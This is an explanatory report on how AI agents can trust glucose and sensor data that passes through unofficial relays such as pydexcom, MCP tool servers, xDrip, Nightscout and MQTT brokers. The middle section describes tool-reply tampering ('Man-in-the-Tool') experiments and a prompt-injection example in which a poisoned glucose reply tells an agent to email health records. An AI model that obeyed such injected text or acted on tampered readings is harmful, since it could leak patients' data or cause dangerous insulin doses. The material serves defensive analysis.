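# Trust and provenance when AI agents use data passed through unofficial intermediaries

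## How data reaches an AI agent through unofficial intermediaries

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop and can act on what they return. For example, it can query an airline's database, read the reply and rebook a seat. Much of the data that agents use in this way passes through apps, caches, web scrapers and small adapter programs, many of them run by volunteers or resellers with no tie to the data's producer. How far an agent can rely on the data depends on what each program did to it and how much of that the agent can find out.

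The origin is the device, person or organisation that first produced a piece of data. A relay is any program or service that receives data and passes it on, changed or unchanged. A tool server is a program that offers data or functions to an agent, commonly over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets one agent use servers from many developers. The agent receives a list of the server's tools with a short description of each, calls one, and gets a reply, usually as text. That text goes into the model's input with the user's question, and the model chooses its next step based on the whole input.

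An unofficial intermediary is a relay that the origin of the data has neither authorised nor undertaken to support. The term doesn't imply that the relay is malicious or inaccurate. For example, Dexcom, a US maker of glucose sensors, reviews companies that apply for full access to its API and reserves the right to decline them. It also has a real-time cloud interface for authorised software, and the regulatory summary on Innolitics lists treatment decisions among that interface's permitted uses. A volunteer's program that logs in with a user's password and fetches the same glucose reading is unofficial, even if it copies every digit correctly.

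### The path of one glucose reading

A continuous glucose monitor is a small body-worn sensor that estimates glucose every few minutes. Suppose a person with type 1 diabetes asks an agent whether they need a correction dose, meaning extra insulin to bring down a high reading. The agent looks up the current value and gets 200 mg/dL (11.1 mmol/L). Too much insulin can push glucose dangerously low, so the number matters. It has travelled like this:

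1. The sensor sends a reading to the user's phone over Bluetooth. In the manual for its ONE system, Dexcom gives an interval of five minutes and a range of six metres. After a lost connection, the transmitter sends up to three hours of missed readings.
2. The vendor's app displays the reading and uploads it. Dexcom notes that this works only while the phone has internet access and the app is running.
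3. The vendor's cloud stores the reading. A service named Share lets family members follow it from their own phones.
4. An unofficial client library, pydexcom, logs in to Share with the user's own name and password and downloads the record.
5. A community tool server calls pydexcom and turns the record into a line of text.
6. The agent reads the line and answers.

Dexcom controls the first three steps and has made no promise about the fourth or fifth.

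Some chains like this one are public. Glama's *Dexcom G7 MCP Server*, an entry in a directory of tool servers, lists pydexcom as a dependency and disclaims any affiliation with Dexcom. Its sample reply gives 120 mg/dL (6.66 mmol/L), a steady trend, and a date and time with no time zone. The pydexcom source code rounds mmol/L to one decimal, which would give 6.7, so the server evidently does its own conversion. The difference is harmless, but it shows that even a simple relay does calculations as well as copying data.

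The dosing question is realistic too. Code on Glama for a server named T1D Manager defines one tool that fetches a Dexcom reading and another that suggests an insulin dose. The calculator takes five numbers: current glucose, target glucose, sensitivity factor (how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose), carbohydrates in the meal, and the ratio of carbohydrate to insulin. It has no input for the age of the reading, and none for insulin still active from an earlier dose. The usual correction formula is

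correction dose = (current glucose − target glucose) / sensitivity factor

With an illustrative target of 100 mg/dL and a factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, a reading of 200 gives 2 units. If the person's glucose is really 120, the same formula gives 0.4 units.

### Why people build these relays

Speed is probably the main reason. Data from the phone apps reaches the official API one hour late in the United States and three hours late elsewhere, according to *Endpoints*, a page of Dexcom's developer documentation. On the library's page at PyPI, the main index of Python packages, the maintainers of pydexcom recommend the official interface for trends and statistics but describe it as retrospective and unsuited to real-time reading. The Share route is much quicker, with a usual delay of 5 to 15 minutes according to the developer of Glama's *Dexcom Share MCP Server*. *If Only My CGM Could Speak* (Cui,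 Emami and colleagues, 2026) uses 2 mg/dL per minute as an example threshold for a rapid rise or fall. At that rate, glucose changes by 20 mg/dL during a ten-minute delay, and would change by 120 mg/dL during an hour's delay if the rise or fall lasted that long.

People also have other reasons to use unofficial tools. Share needs only a username and password, while the official API requires a registered developer and a formal authorisation flow. Vendors' own reporting tools are also rigid. Cui and colleagues note that a user who wants to compare weekdays with weekends has to download the data and calculate the comparison. Some of this software began with families. People with type 1 diabetes and parents of children with it built Nightscout, a web portal for monitoring glucose remotely, and volunteers help to maintain it.

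Users give up any commitment that the interface will stay the same. The FreeStyle Libre, a sensor from Abbott, has a comparable community server, and the developer of Glama's *Freestyle Libre MCP Server* warns that its default, reverse-engineered interface "may change without notice". Dexcom's interface has already changed. According to a comment in the pydexcom code, Share used to return the trend as a number and now returns a word. Libraries change too. The relay code for T1D Manager on Glama logs in with an option that the current pydexcom no longer accepts, so with that version the call would fail with an error. Such an error is visible, but a change in the meaning of a field might go unnoticed.

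The official route is not necessarily safer, because its readings can be older. According to Glama's *T1D Manager* listing, T1D Manager has since moved to Dexcom's official API and has kept its insulin calculator. For a user outside the United States, the change means readings about three hours old instead of a few minutes old. Dexcom tells users of Clarity, its own reporting service, not to base treatment decisions on it because its information is outdated. Glama's *Dexcom MCP Server* uses the official API and can fall back on Share when that fails, so it may deliver a reading an hour old on one call and a few minutes old on the next.

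Some unofficial relays are also built more carefully than their status would suggest. *nightscout-mcp*, a server by the developer oliver-virt, gives the age of each current reading. It can read Nightscout data but cannot change it, and its documentation warns that readings "can be stale, missing or wrong". oliver-virt deliberately left out the suggested insulin amount that Nightscout can calculate.

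### Five properties of a relayed value

Whether an agent can trust a number depends on at least five properties. Any one of the five described below can be missing while the other four hold.

Authenticity means that the data comes from the party named as its source. The Libre server logs in through a follower account, which can list several patients, and its tool for the current glucose reading needs a patient ID. If the agent supplies the ID of the user's brother, it gets a reading of 200 that is recent, unaltered, accurate and has full context, but is the brother's. Dexcom also keeps a sandbox for test data at a separate web address, and a misconfigured server could return a test account's reading as if it were the user's.

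Integrity means that nobody has changed the data since a stated point. It does not make the data true. Suppose the sensor estimates 197, a relay rounds this to 200, and a fingerstick test at the same moment also gives 200. The agent receives a more accurate number than the sensor sent, from the right person and on time, but the number has lost its integrity because the relay changed it. Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer use the word more broadly in *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), counting accuracy, completeness and quality as parts of integrity. The narrow sense is more useful for relays, because a digital signature can show that data has not changed but not that it was right to begin with.

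Freshness means that the data is recent enough for its use and is not a replay of an old message. pydexcom has two functions with similar names. One returns the "latest" reading from the past 24 hours, and the other returns the "current" reading only if it is from the past ten minutes. If the user's phone went offline overnight, a server that calls the "latest" function can return last night's glucose reading of 200, even though that reading is from the right person, unaltered, and was correct when the sensor took it. A timestamp helps, but it is only as reliable as the clock that produced it. Dexcom cautions that the device's system time is not true UTC, because clocks drift and users can change them.

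A reading is accurate when it matches the actual value of what it measures. A glucose monitor's reading is an estimate. Dexcom's *Glossary* describes how a user can enter a fingerstick result as a reference point for calculating that estimate from the sensor signal. Dexcom also tells users to switch to a blood glucose meter when readings do not match symptoms. If the sensor reads 200 when blood glucose is 150, the agent will receive the wrong number even if every intermediary passes it on promptly and unchanged.

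Data is complete if it includes what the decision requires, so completeness depends on the question. A good current reading is enough to answer "am I above my target?" but not to work out a correction dose, because the user may have injected four units of insulin half an hour ago. The raw Share record has three time fields, a value and a trend, but no field for insulin. nightscout-mcp has a separate tool for active insulin, which relies on data from the user's automated insulin system. An agent that receives only Share data has to ask the user about recent insulin doses.

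### How a relay does harm

The most innocent cause is a mistake, such as a bug, a wrong setting or a misunderstanding. In the T1D Manager relay code, each entry in the glucose history has a field for the change since the previous reading, but the developer set it to a constant zero and left a note to calculate it later. The server's main tool calculates the change itself, so the placeholder doesn't affect it, but any other program that used the field would report steady glucose even while it was rising. Developers can also make mistakes about the source of the data. The developer of Glama's *Dexcom + Carb Search* wrongly describes pydexcom as Dexcom's "official Python SDK", and an agent that believed this would treat the data as coming through an official channel. Mistakes in this kind of software can injure people; an insulin overdose in 2019 involved readings from an unofficial glucose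 app.

Loss of context is harder to spot, because every value that arrives may be correct. The same T1D Manager code reduces each reading's time to hours and minutes, with no date or time zone. Its main tool also prints the change between the two most recent readings from the past half hour, but not the time between them. A rise of 20 mg/dL over five minutes is much faster than the same rise over 25 minutes, but the agent sees "+20" for both. This kind of processing is ordinary, and research systems do similar work. In *HiMe*, a platform for health agents (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), wearable readings travel in batches through a phone to an adapter that converts formats and removes duplicates before the agent sees anything. Any such step can drop a unit or a source name.

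An intermediary can also tamper with data deliberately. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the term "Man-in-the-Tool" for an attacker who alters what tools return without touching the model or its instructions. They built a program that intercepts and rewrites tool replies, and tested it on five models from 2024. In one experiment, the agents judged factual claims with the help of ten retrieved passages. Without an attack, 7.9% of their verdicts were wrong. With one poisoned passage in ten, 40.2% of the verdicts they committed to were wrong, and with three, 55.8%. False passages in a neutral newswire style misled the agents more often than formal, citation-heavy ones (54.8% against 42.4%). Newer models may well do better, but the finding about style is a concern for sensor data, because a bare number with a unit is about as neutral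 as text can be. A model router, which forwards traffic between an agent and the company running its model, can also intercept and rewrite what passes through it.

The three causes can look identical to the agent. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, gave small open-weight models the outputs of four network-intrusion detectors and replaced some of those outputs with plausible wrong answers, which were meant to represent compromised, misconfigured and drifting tools alike. When one of the four detectors was corrupted, the accuracy of models without a verification step fell from nearly perfect to between 50% and 72%. The cause matters more for choosing a check. A bug that confuses mg/dL with mmol/L turns a glucose reading of 200 into 11.1 or 3,600, and a simple range test will catch either, but someone who wants to provoke an overdose will pick a number like 200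 that passes the test.

### False data and hidden instructions

Most security research on agents deals with a different problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that a tool returns. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) traces the weakness to the models themselves, which do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text in the same input. For example, a poisoned glucose reply might contain the reading followed by a sentence telling the agent to email the user's health records to a stranger. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) lists Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot among the commercial products on which such attacks have worked. An attacker who only wants to cause a wrong insulin dose can simply send a false reading, which contains no instruction to detect.

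A defence against hidden instructions may not stop false data. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes that a model extract from each reply only the data the agent needs, in the expected format and within logical limits. For the glucose tool, that might mean one whole number in a plausible range. This would remove the instruction to email the records but let through a false reading of 200. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), another injection defence, assumes that all retrieved content reaches the agent unaltered and puts tampering on the network out of scope. That is a reasonable limit for a research problem, but it excludes much of what can go wrong in a chain of relays.

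Verifying the source of data also doesn't ensure that it is free of injected commands. A signature on the glucose reading would show that the number came from Dexcom and that nobody has changed it. But the *Dexcom + Carb Search* server also returns web search results about food, and checking the glucose number would not detect a command hidden in a recipe page. Even a signed message can contain an injection if it has a free-text field, because the signature covers the malicious sentence too.

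Ordinary scepticism seems to help agents handle false data. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested agents with corrupted results from web search, a second AI model and a program that runs code. Prompting the agents to verify what they received made them adopt fewer wrong results from all three tools, and largely preserved their accuracy when the results were correct. The user with a glucose reading of 200 might simply verify it with a fingerstick test before the injection.

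## Glucose readings relayed by unofficial apps

A glucose reading can also reach an agent without going through the vendor's cloud. People with diabetes move readings between apps on one phone or into databases they run themselves, much of it with software from three volunteer projects. xDrip (xDrip+ in its current version) is an Android app that collects readings from several makes of sensor and passes them on. AAPS is an Android app that calculates insulin doses and sends them to a pump. Nightscout, the remote-monitoring portal, stores glucose readings along with records of insulin and food. AAPS can dose without the user confirming each dose, so its developers have already run into many of the problems a dosing agent would have. Their instructions and release notes describe these problems in some detail but don't include counts of how often they occur.

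### How the readings travel

On the shortest route, xDrip connects directly to the sensor's transmitter over Bluetooth, without the vendor's app or internet access. According to AAPS's *xDrip settings*, a Dexcom G6 or ONE transmitter can connect to only one phone app, plus a Dexcom receiver or a pump, so the user has to uninstall Dexcom's app first. The user also loses Dexcom's Clarity reports. With current transmitters, xDrip uses the transmitter's own algorithm, so its readings are normally still Dexcom's estimates.

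Abbott's first FreeStyle Libre has no Bluetooth, so users attach a reader such as the MiaoMiao, which scans the sensor and forwards its signal to the phone. Some Libre models also need a separate program to calculate glucose from that signal. The resulting reading depends on that program as well as the sensor.

xDrip can broadcast a reading to other apps on the same phone with hardly any delay, but the number may change on the way. xDrip+'s *Inter-app settings* lets the user choose between raw data and data that xDrip has filtered or calibrated, and a separate switch applies noise smoothing to the broadcast value. If the sensor gives 209 and the smoothed value is 200, the next app receives 200 when smoothing is on and 209 when it is off. The AAPS developers tell users to turn smoothing on so that both apps show the same number. Users can also restrict the broadcast to one named app. A misplaced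 capital letter in that name stops AAPS from receiving anything, which is easy to notice.

A glucose reading may arrive without information about the sensor that produced it. In December 2024 the AAPS developers extended a dosing feature to Libre 2 and Libre 3 users, but according to AAPS's *Release notes* it was not fully working, because AAPS still needed xDrip to identify the sensor properly. AAPS limits some dosing based on the source of its readings, so a missing sensor name can change the app's behaviour even when the glucose value is correct.

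xDrip also has a small web server that imitates part of Nightscout's interface. It is mainly for smartwatches, but a developer could easily connect an agent's tool server to it. The server always sends glucose in mg/dL. It also sends a units hint, which gives the user's preferred unit and may therefore be "mmol". A developer who took the hint as the unit of the value would turn the example reading into 200 mmol/L, which is 18 times too high. The age of the sensor and any warnings from the program that collects the readings come only if the request asks for them, and another option removes fields to shorten the reply.

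By default, only programs on the same phone can reach this server, and they need no password. The user can open it to the local network, with a shared secret but no encryption. If a program sends the wrong secret, xDrip refuses the request, which can help a household with two phones avoid mixing up two people's readings. The same interface accepts some commands, so a tool server with access to it could, for example, snooze alerts as well as read glucose.

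If users want to keep the vendor's app, xDrip can act as a "companion app" and read the glucose value from the official Dexcom app's notifications. The AAPS developers warn that readings may arrive late this way. A notification also contains much less than the original record, only a number and perhaps a trend arrow. xDrip presumably attaches the time when the notification appeared, not the time of the measurement. If the vendor's app froze, its last notification could look much like a steady glucose level.

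Following a cloud account works over any distance. xDrip can log in to Dexcom Share as a follower. xDrip's comparison of follower schemes suggests this when the main phone has to run a Dexcom app. Readings arrive with the usual Share delay, and no new ones arrive while the main phone is offline. On a single phone, xDrip can work alongside the official Dexcom app without internet access.

Nightscout is a shared database that some programs upload to and others download from. Its main advantage is that it can hold the insulin doses and carbohydrates that a Share record lacks. Its speed depends partly on which of two interfaces a program uses. The older interface, v1, gives AAPS only two days of data and sends all of it again at every reconnection. After frequent disconnections, AAPS pauses a v1 connection for 15 minutes. The newer interface, v3, can fetch up to three months of data and has no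 such pause, but without a permanent connection its updates arrive some minutes later.

Users can chain these routes. The 200 might go from Dexcom's app into a notification, from there to xDrip, by broadcast to AAPS, then to Nightscout, and through a tool server to the agent. The tool server would probably present it as a Nightscout reading, and the agent could not tell from the number alone that xDrip had copied it from a notification.

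### Duplicated and missing treatments

AAPS keeps running estimates of active insulin and of carbohydrates the body has yet to absorb. Both estimates will be wrong if AAPS counts a treatment twice. This may happen when AAPS passes a treatment to xDrip, xDrip uploads it to Nightscout, and AAPS reads it back. The AAPS instructions therefore tell users to switch off xDrip's uploading of treatments.

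A doubled record can push the dose in either direction. Take the earlier example, with a target of 100 mg/dL and a sensitivity of 50 mg/dL per unit, and subtract active insulin from the result:

dose = (200 − 100) / 50 − active insulin = 2 − active insulin

If the user has 1 unit still active, the correct dose is 1 unit. If a relay has recorded the earlier injection twice, active insulin appears to be 2 units, so the formula gives a dose of zero and glucose stays high. Duplicate carbohydrate entries have the opposite effect. For someone who needs 1 unit for every 10 grams, counting a 20-gram snack twice adds 2 unnecessary units.

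A missing treatment is more dangerous than a doubled injection, because the formula then gives 2 units when the user needs 1. For a time, AAPS missed some treatments by design. According to its notes for version 3.2, from October 2023, v3 does not receive updates that other programs make through v1, although v1 does receive changes made through v3. With a permanent v3 connection, treatments that a user typed into Nightscout's web page did not reach AAPS. A parent could log an injection there, see it on the screen, and reasonably assume that AAPS had it too. An agent that read Nightscout through one interface while advising someone whose AAPS used the other could be working from a different treatment history than the one in AAPS.

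The developers' main remedy is to have only one program write to the database. In January 2021 they forced an upload-only setting on all users of version 2.8.1, so that AAPS sent data to Nightscout but took no treatments back. Users could reverse this only in engineering mode, and the developers told them not to if any other app, such as xDrip, handled treatments. A year later, version 3.0 stopped accepting deletions and modifications made in Nightscout. In the 2023 notes, the developers "highly" recommend that AAPS gather all the data and act as the single uploader, while every other device only reads. The advice also covers glucose readings, including those a connector fetches from Dexcom Share.

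A software update can also erase context. AAPS version 3.0 did not carry data over to its new database, so active insulin and carbohydrates restarted at zero. The developers warned users about this and advised them to update when they had no active insulin or carbohydrates. An agent that queried AAPS just after a user updated with insulin still active would find a valid record showing no active insulin.

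### Noisy, early and late readings

Sensors sometimes produce erratic signals, and xDrip can withhold readings whose noise exceeds a user-set limit. This is a sensible safety feature, but readings with noise just below the limit still reach the next app. If that app reads only the glucose value, it can't tell a doubtful 200 from a clean one. Smoothing creates a similar problem, since a smoothed series looks more reliable than the signal behind it.

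New sensors need time to settle. The AAPS developers warn against using data from a Libre sensor's first hour, because the values "can be extremely high" and lead AAPS to wrong decisions. xDrip can't start a Libre sensor itself, so the user has to enter the exact start time. A wrong time could presumably make a sensor that is still warming up look ready. The developers also warn about restarting a Dexcom sensor to use it beyond its intended life. The user has to remove recent transmitters to do this, and readings afterwards can be far off, which the developers call dangerous for anyone whose insulin delivery is automated.

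Delayed readings change the dose even when each was correct at the time it was measured. If AAPS paused its connection to Nightscout for 15 minutes while glucose was falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, the agent's latest reading would still be 200 mg/dL when the actual value was 170. The simple correction formula would give 2 units instead of 1.4, and the falling glucose would be a reason to give even less.

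Volunteer projects, like vendors, sometimes change how their software connects to other programs. The October 2019 release of AAPS dropped support for one patched version of Dexcom's app and required another. The October 2023 release required users to reselect xDrip as their glucose source because of internal changes. Users had notice of these changes. AAPS also restricts old versions to push users to update. Sixty days after the app announces a new version, an out-of-date copy falls back to a mode that can only reduce or suspend insulin, and 30 days later it can only make suggestions. Few tool servers for agents are likely to have anything comparable.

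### The 2019 insulin overdose

On 17 May 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients about unauthorised diabetes devices after it received a report of an insulin overdose. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) includes most of the agency's account. The patient wore an FDA-authorised glucose sensor. An unauthorised device received the sensor's electronic signal, converted it to glucose values with an unauthorised algorithm, and sent the values to an unauthorised automated dosing system. The values were repeatedly too high, so the system gave too much insulin, and the patient needed medical treatment.

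*Patient Use of Unapproved Diabetes Management Devices Poses Insulin Dosing Risks* (Mulero, 2019) quotes the developers of OpenAPS, the open-source project whose dosing algorithm the patient's system apparently used. They said that the FDA's warning resulted from a single patient outside the United States who wore a FreeStyle Libre with a MiaoMiao reader. They did not know which dosing system or which version of the algorithm the patient had used, and their efforts to learn more had failed. The FDA declined to comment on specific products. Its press release describes the glucose monitor as "illegally marketed", and the agency was also pursuing manufacturers at the time, so this part of the chain was probably a commercial product and not a volunteer's program.

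AJMC's *FDA Issues Warning on Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas* cites a joint statement in which developers said the patient recovered. The trade publication Medtech Insight wrote that the patient "nearly died", but the FDA wrote only that the overdose required medical intervention.

Medtech Insight's *QUOTED. 22 May 2019. US FDA* (2019) reproduces an FDA statement that "it is unclear whether the insulin overdose resulted from inaccurate glucose values" or from a fault in the dosing software, which might have misinterpreted the signal it received. This seems to conflict with the FDA's statement, a few lines earlier, that the system had responded to incorrect high values sent by the glucose monitor. Perhaps investigators knew that the dosing system had acted on high values but could not establish whether the monitor had sent them. The FDA's account doesn't mention a log of the values leaving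 the converter or a log of the values the dosing system used, though comparing the two might have settled the question.

Repetition probably made the error worse. Suppose true glucose is 120 and the converter keeps reporting 200. A dosing system that subtracts active insulin gives 2 units and then waits. As that insulin is used up, true glucose falls, but the reported value is still 200, so the system gives more. Each new reading seems to confirm the last, although all come from the same faulty converter. A person who got the same number from an agent several times in an evening could make the same mistake.

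One report is not enough to show how common such events are. AJMC put the number of do-it-yourself system users in the thousands, and nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. Assigning blame is also generally hard. In a Consumer Reports investigation of diabetes devices, one interviewee said that when someone uses more than one device, it is easy to blame the other device or the user. The magazine adds that adverse event reports cannot prove on their own that a device caused an injury.

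### Complaints about commercial apps

Commercial apps also have connection problems. Turner and Stawarz (2025), in *Understanding Device Integrations Within Diabetes Apps*, searched the New Zealand and UK versions of Google Play and identified 21 apps that could import data from other devices. They left out do-it-yourself apps, for which reviews are harder to find. In October and November 2023, they collected up to 50 reviews per app that were from the previous 12 months and mentioned a specific feature. Of the 602 reviews, 327 were negative, 187 positive, and 88 neutral or mixed. Problems came up in 378 reviews, and 280 described problems with device connections.

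| Problem | Reviews | Share of the 378 |
|---|---|---|
| Could not connect to a device | 95 | 25.1% |
| Could not store, manage or access data | 49 (probably 83) | 22% |
| Unreliable alerts | 35 | 9.2% |
| Software updates | 31 | 8.5% |
| Hardware faults | 24 | 6.4% |
| Could not access the app or service | 12 | 3.2% |

The published count of 49 data problems does not match its percentage, since 49 is only 13% of 378. A count of 83 would fit the percentage and bring the total to 280, so 49 is probably a misprint.

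These figures can't be read as failure rates, because people tend to write reviews when they are very pleased or very annoyed, and the cap of 50 gives a little-used app the same weight as one with 26,000 reviews. The individual complaints are still useful because they describe the same failures the volunteer projects warn about. One parent of a three-year-old wrote that since a recent update, Abbott's official follower app had gone up to an hour without a new value, and that low-glucose alarms came after the parent had already treated the problem. Another reviewer found that a meter sometimes read more than 70 too high, and said they could have taken a lethal dose of insulin if they had not been checking its readings against a second meter.

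### The case for open-source systems

Many people manage their diabetes well with unofficial software. Cooper, Reinhold and colleagues (2023), in *Glucose Variability Analysis in Two Large-Scale and Real-World Data Sets*, analysed 36,827 days of data from 75 users of open-source automated insulin delivery, most of whom used AAPS. On average, users spent 82% of the time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, 3.7% below 70 and 14.3% above 180. The usual goals for people who need insulin are more than 70% in range, less than 4% below and less than 25% above, so the group averages met all three. Results varied widely, however, and one user spent 14.7% of the time below 70.

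The study has no control group. Its participants chose to donate their data and had used glucose monitors for more than four years on average, so they may have been unusually skilled. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the systems do not cause additional harm, but a study of this kind cannot establish that. They also capped readings between 400 and 1,000 mg/dL at 400 and deleted anything higher. That is reasonable for measuring glucose control, but it removes some of the errors that a faulty relay would produce. This study also had duplicates, and the researchers had to match glucose values and timestamps to find 21 people whose data was already in another collection.

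Randomised trials are stronger evidence. Cooper and colleagues cite several that found one open-source system safe and effective. Regulators have also begun to accept this work. *OS AID Pathways to Regulatory Approval* (Downey, 2023) describes how the non-profit Tidepool obtained FDA clearance in early 2023 for an app based on an algorithm that the diabetes community had developed. Together with the observational data, this makes it hard to argue that software is unsafe just because it is unofficial. But trials and clearances apply to a complete system with known components. They support the use of AAPS with a suitable sensor and pump far more than they support an agent that reads an AAPS user's data through a newly written tool server.

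Patients also have a claim to the data. Reed‐Berendt, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards better Diabetes Data Rights*, trace Nightscout and the open-source dosing systems partly to frustration with manufacturers that restricted users' access to their own readings. Manufacturers reply that regulators' cybersecurity requirements make it necessary to keep their systems closed. European data protection law gives people a right to obtain their data and move it elsewhere, but it doesn't guarantee the continuous, real-time access that dosing decisions need. The EU Data Act goes further by requiring makers of connected devices to let users access and share the data those devices generate, but it doesn't apply in the UK.

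The people with diabetes whom Reed-Berendt and colleagues consulted want real-time access to their data, in a usable format and with relevant metadata. If manufacturers provided that, users would have less need for notification readers and password-based clients, and an agent could get the time, unit and sensor type directly from the origin. Until then, patients who follow advice to avoid unofficial relays will often have to do without current data. After the 2019 warning, the diabetes charity JDRF noted that a growing number of people had benefited from do-it-yourself systems, and that most people with type 1 diabetes were not reaching their glucose goals.

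### Faults in official products

Data from an official source can contain errors that no relay could correct. In November 2025 Abbott told customers to stop using certain Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they gave falsely low glucose readings, which can lead people to skip insulin or eat too much. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem by 7 January 2026.

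The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) System* (2025) describes a bug in version 2.7.0 of Dexcom's official iPhone app that could make the app stop updating and keep showing an old value, with no glucose alerts. That version had 61,355 users. Receivers, watches and pumps with their own connection to the transmitter kept working normally, so in this case a program that collected readings directly over Bluetooth would have had more current data than one that relied on the official app.

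The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2026) describes a different, later defect in which glucose values could queue up while the app ran in the background, and the app then flickered through the old values when the user opened it. xDrip runs on Android, so this bug would not have affected it. But if an Android app released a queue of old notifications in the same way, a relay that stamped each value with its time of arrival would record old readings as new.

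Other recent faults mostly affected warnings:

- Dexcom's G7 and ONE+ apps failed to alert users to unexpected sensor failure, a fault that the FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Apps Correction* puts in the most serious recall class.
- More than 700,000 Dexcom receivers were subject to a recall over a manufacturing problem that could silence audible alerts, as MedTech Dive (2025) reported.
- The Android app for Dexcom's G6 could close unexpectedly, and MedTech Dive reported that users might miss alarms as a result.
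- Abbott's Lingo app had both a security vulnerability and long losses of signal, according to Recall Atlas' *Lingo Biosensor App recall* (2026), which dates the recall to 2 December 2026.

Even an official product can link a glucose reading to the wrong patient. In October 2026, Newsroom America, citing the FDA, reported a software flaw in a Nova Biomedical hospital glucose meter that could cause this error.

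These recalls don't show that official products are less safe than unofficial ones, because official products have many more users and their makers have to investigate faults and notify customers. Nobody issues a recall for a community tool server, so a similar fault there might leave no public record. For someone deciding on a correction dose, the recalls mainly show which second reading is worth having. A fingerstick test can reveal both a frozen app and a faulty sensor, whereas a receiver with its own link to the transmitter would have exposed the frozen G7 app but repeated a faulty sensor's error.

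## Sensor networks and radio broadcasts

The apps in a glucose chain mostly pass a reading to a known program. Many other sensors send their data to anyone listening. Home sensors often do this through a message broker. Ships and aircraft use radio, and volunteers and companies collect the signals and pass them on. An agent can easily read either kind of feed, but the messages usually carry no proof of who sent them.

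### How MQTT passes a message

MQTT is a messaging protocol for devices with little memory or power, and it is widely used in home automation. Suppose the user with the glucose sensor wants the reading on a kitchen display. A program on the phone, the publisher, sends "200" to a topic named home/glucose. A server called the broker passes the message to every subscriber, or program that has asked for that topic. The publisher and the subscribers never connect to each other. Ghazi Asgar and Reddy explain in *Analysis of Misconfigured IoT MQTT Deployments and a Lightweight Exposure Detection System* (2025) that a subscriber can also ask for many topics at once with a wildcard. A tool server that subscribes to home/# would receive the glucose reading along with data from the lights and the thermostat.

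A bridge connects one broker to another. If a bridge copies home/glucose to a clinic's broker, the clinic's broker can identify only the bridge as its client. It can't identify the phone that published the reading or any rules the home broker applied to it.

The message itself reveals little about its sender. The MQTT 5.0 standard, from the industry standards body OASIS, defines no field for the publisher's name or the time of publication. A publisher can add its name as a "user property", which the broker must forward unaltered, but any other program could add the same name. Subscribers that use the older version 3.1.1 don't receive user properties. The topic isn't firm evidence either, because the standard allows the broker to deliver a message under a different topic name.

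MQTT can also deliver old values. If a publisher marks a message as retained, the broker stores it and sends it to each new subscriber. Andy Stanford-Clark, answering a question in *How many retained messages per topic are stored and delivered* (2020), compared this to a "one-message-deep buffer" for each topic. A display that restarts can therefore show a value immediately, but a new subscriber may also get a stale reading, such as last night's 200.

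The broker flags such a message as retained, so the subscriber can tell that it is not live. The flag doesn't show how old the reading is, and a tool server that passes on only the number drops the flag.

A publisher can limit the problem by setting an expiry interval on each message. The broker subtracts the time the message has waited and sends the remainder to the subscriber. If the phone sets an interval of 600 seconds and the reading waits for 360, the subscriber receives an interval of 240. A developer who knows that the phone always sets 600 can work out that the reading spent six minutes in the broker, but not how long it took to reach the broker. Without an interval, the message never expires. The OPC Foundation, which maintains a standard for industrial equipment, requires publishers that use MQTT 5.0 to set an interval on retained messages and to send a new message before the old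 one expires.

Old values may also come from crashes. Mosquitto, a widely used broker, can save its stored messages to disk, every 30 minutes by default. After a crash, it could presumably restart with a retained reading older than the last one it delivered.

### Access rules and proof of origin

A broker can control who writes to a topic. In Mosquitto, the owner can list which usernames may read or write each topic, and one pattern rule can restrict every user to a topic that contains their own username. With such a rule, a message on sensor/phone/data should come from a client that logged in as "phone".

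This is good protection, but the subscriber receives no evidence of it and has to assume that the rule exists, that the broker applied it, and that nobody else has the phone's password. The last assumption is weak on many networks because, according to *Security Analysis of a Communication Protocol* (2026), MQTT sends usernames and passwords in plain text unless the owner adds encryption. Encryption protects the connection to the broker, but the broker can still read and change the message. Mosquitto evidently keeps some record of who published a retained message, since by default it checks that the source still has access before resending it, but it doesn't pass that record on to subscribers.

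*Security and robustness analysis of encrypted communications for local home automation* (2026) compares MQTT with ESPHome's native interface, in which the home automation hub connects directly to each device. If each device has its own key, a stolen key exposes only that device, whereas a compromised MQTT broker can affect all of them. With direct connections, the hub can also be more confident about which device sent a value, though an agent that reads from the hub still has to trust the hub.

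A login can offer almost no protection if the message broker doesn't also restrict which topics each user can access. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that in February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, was trying to steer his own DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated. DJI's broker required a valid token but didn't restrict access by topic, according to DroneXL (2026), so the token for one vacuum let Azdoufal read messages from every device on the network, including camera feeds and floor plans. DJI fixed this flaw with two automatic patches, on 8 and 10 February.

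Stronger authentication helps only while the keys stay secret. Matter, a smart-home standard, gives each device its own credentials. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers copied the credentials of a commercial smart plug and three example devices onto replicas. Because the replicas held the right keys, they passed the controller's verification and could send it false data and intercept every command meant for the originals. A copy of the controller's credentials also worked, even on devices the owner added afterward.

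### How many brokers are open

Censys, a company that scans the public internet, reports in *Unauthenticated Message Queues are a Problem* that it found more than 650,000 hosts with an MQTT service. More than 480,000 accepted a connection from anyone, and 407,000 let an anonymous client subscribe. Censys then listened to the open hosts for up to a minute each, and 28,595 sent at least one message. Some messages were harmless weather data, but others included camera addresses and what looked like login details.

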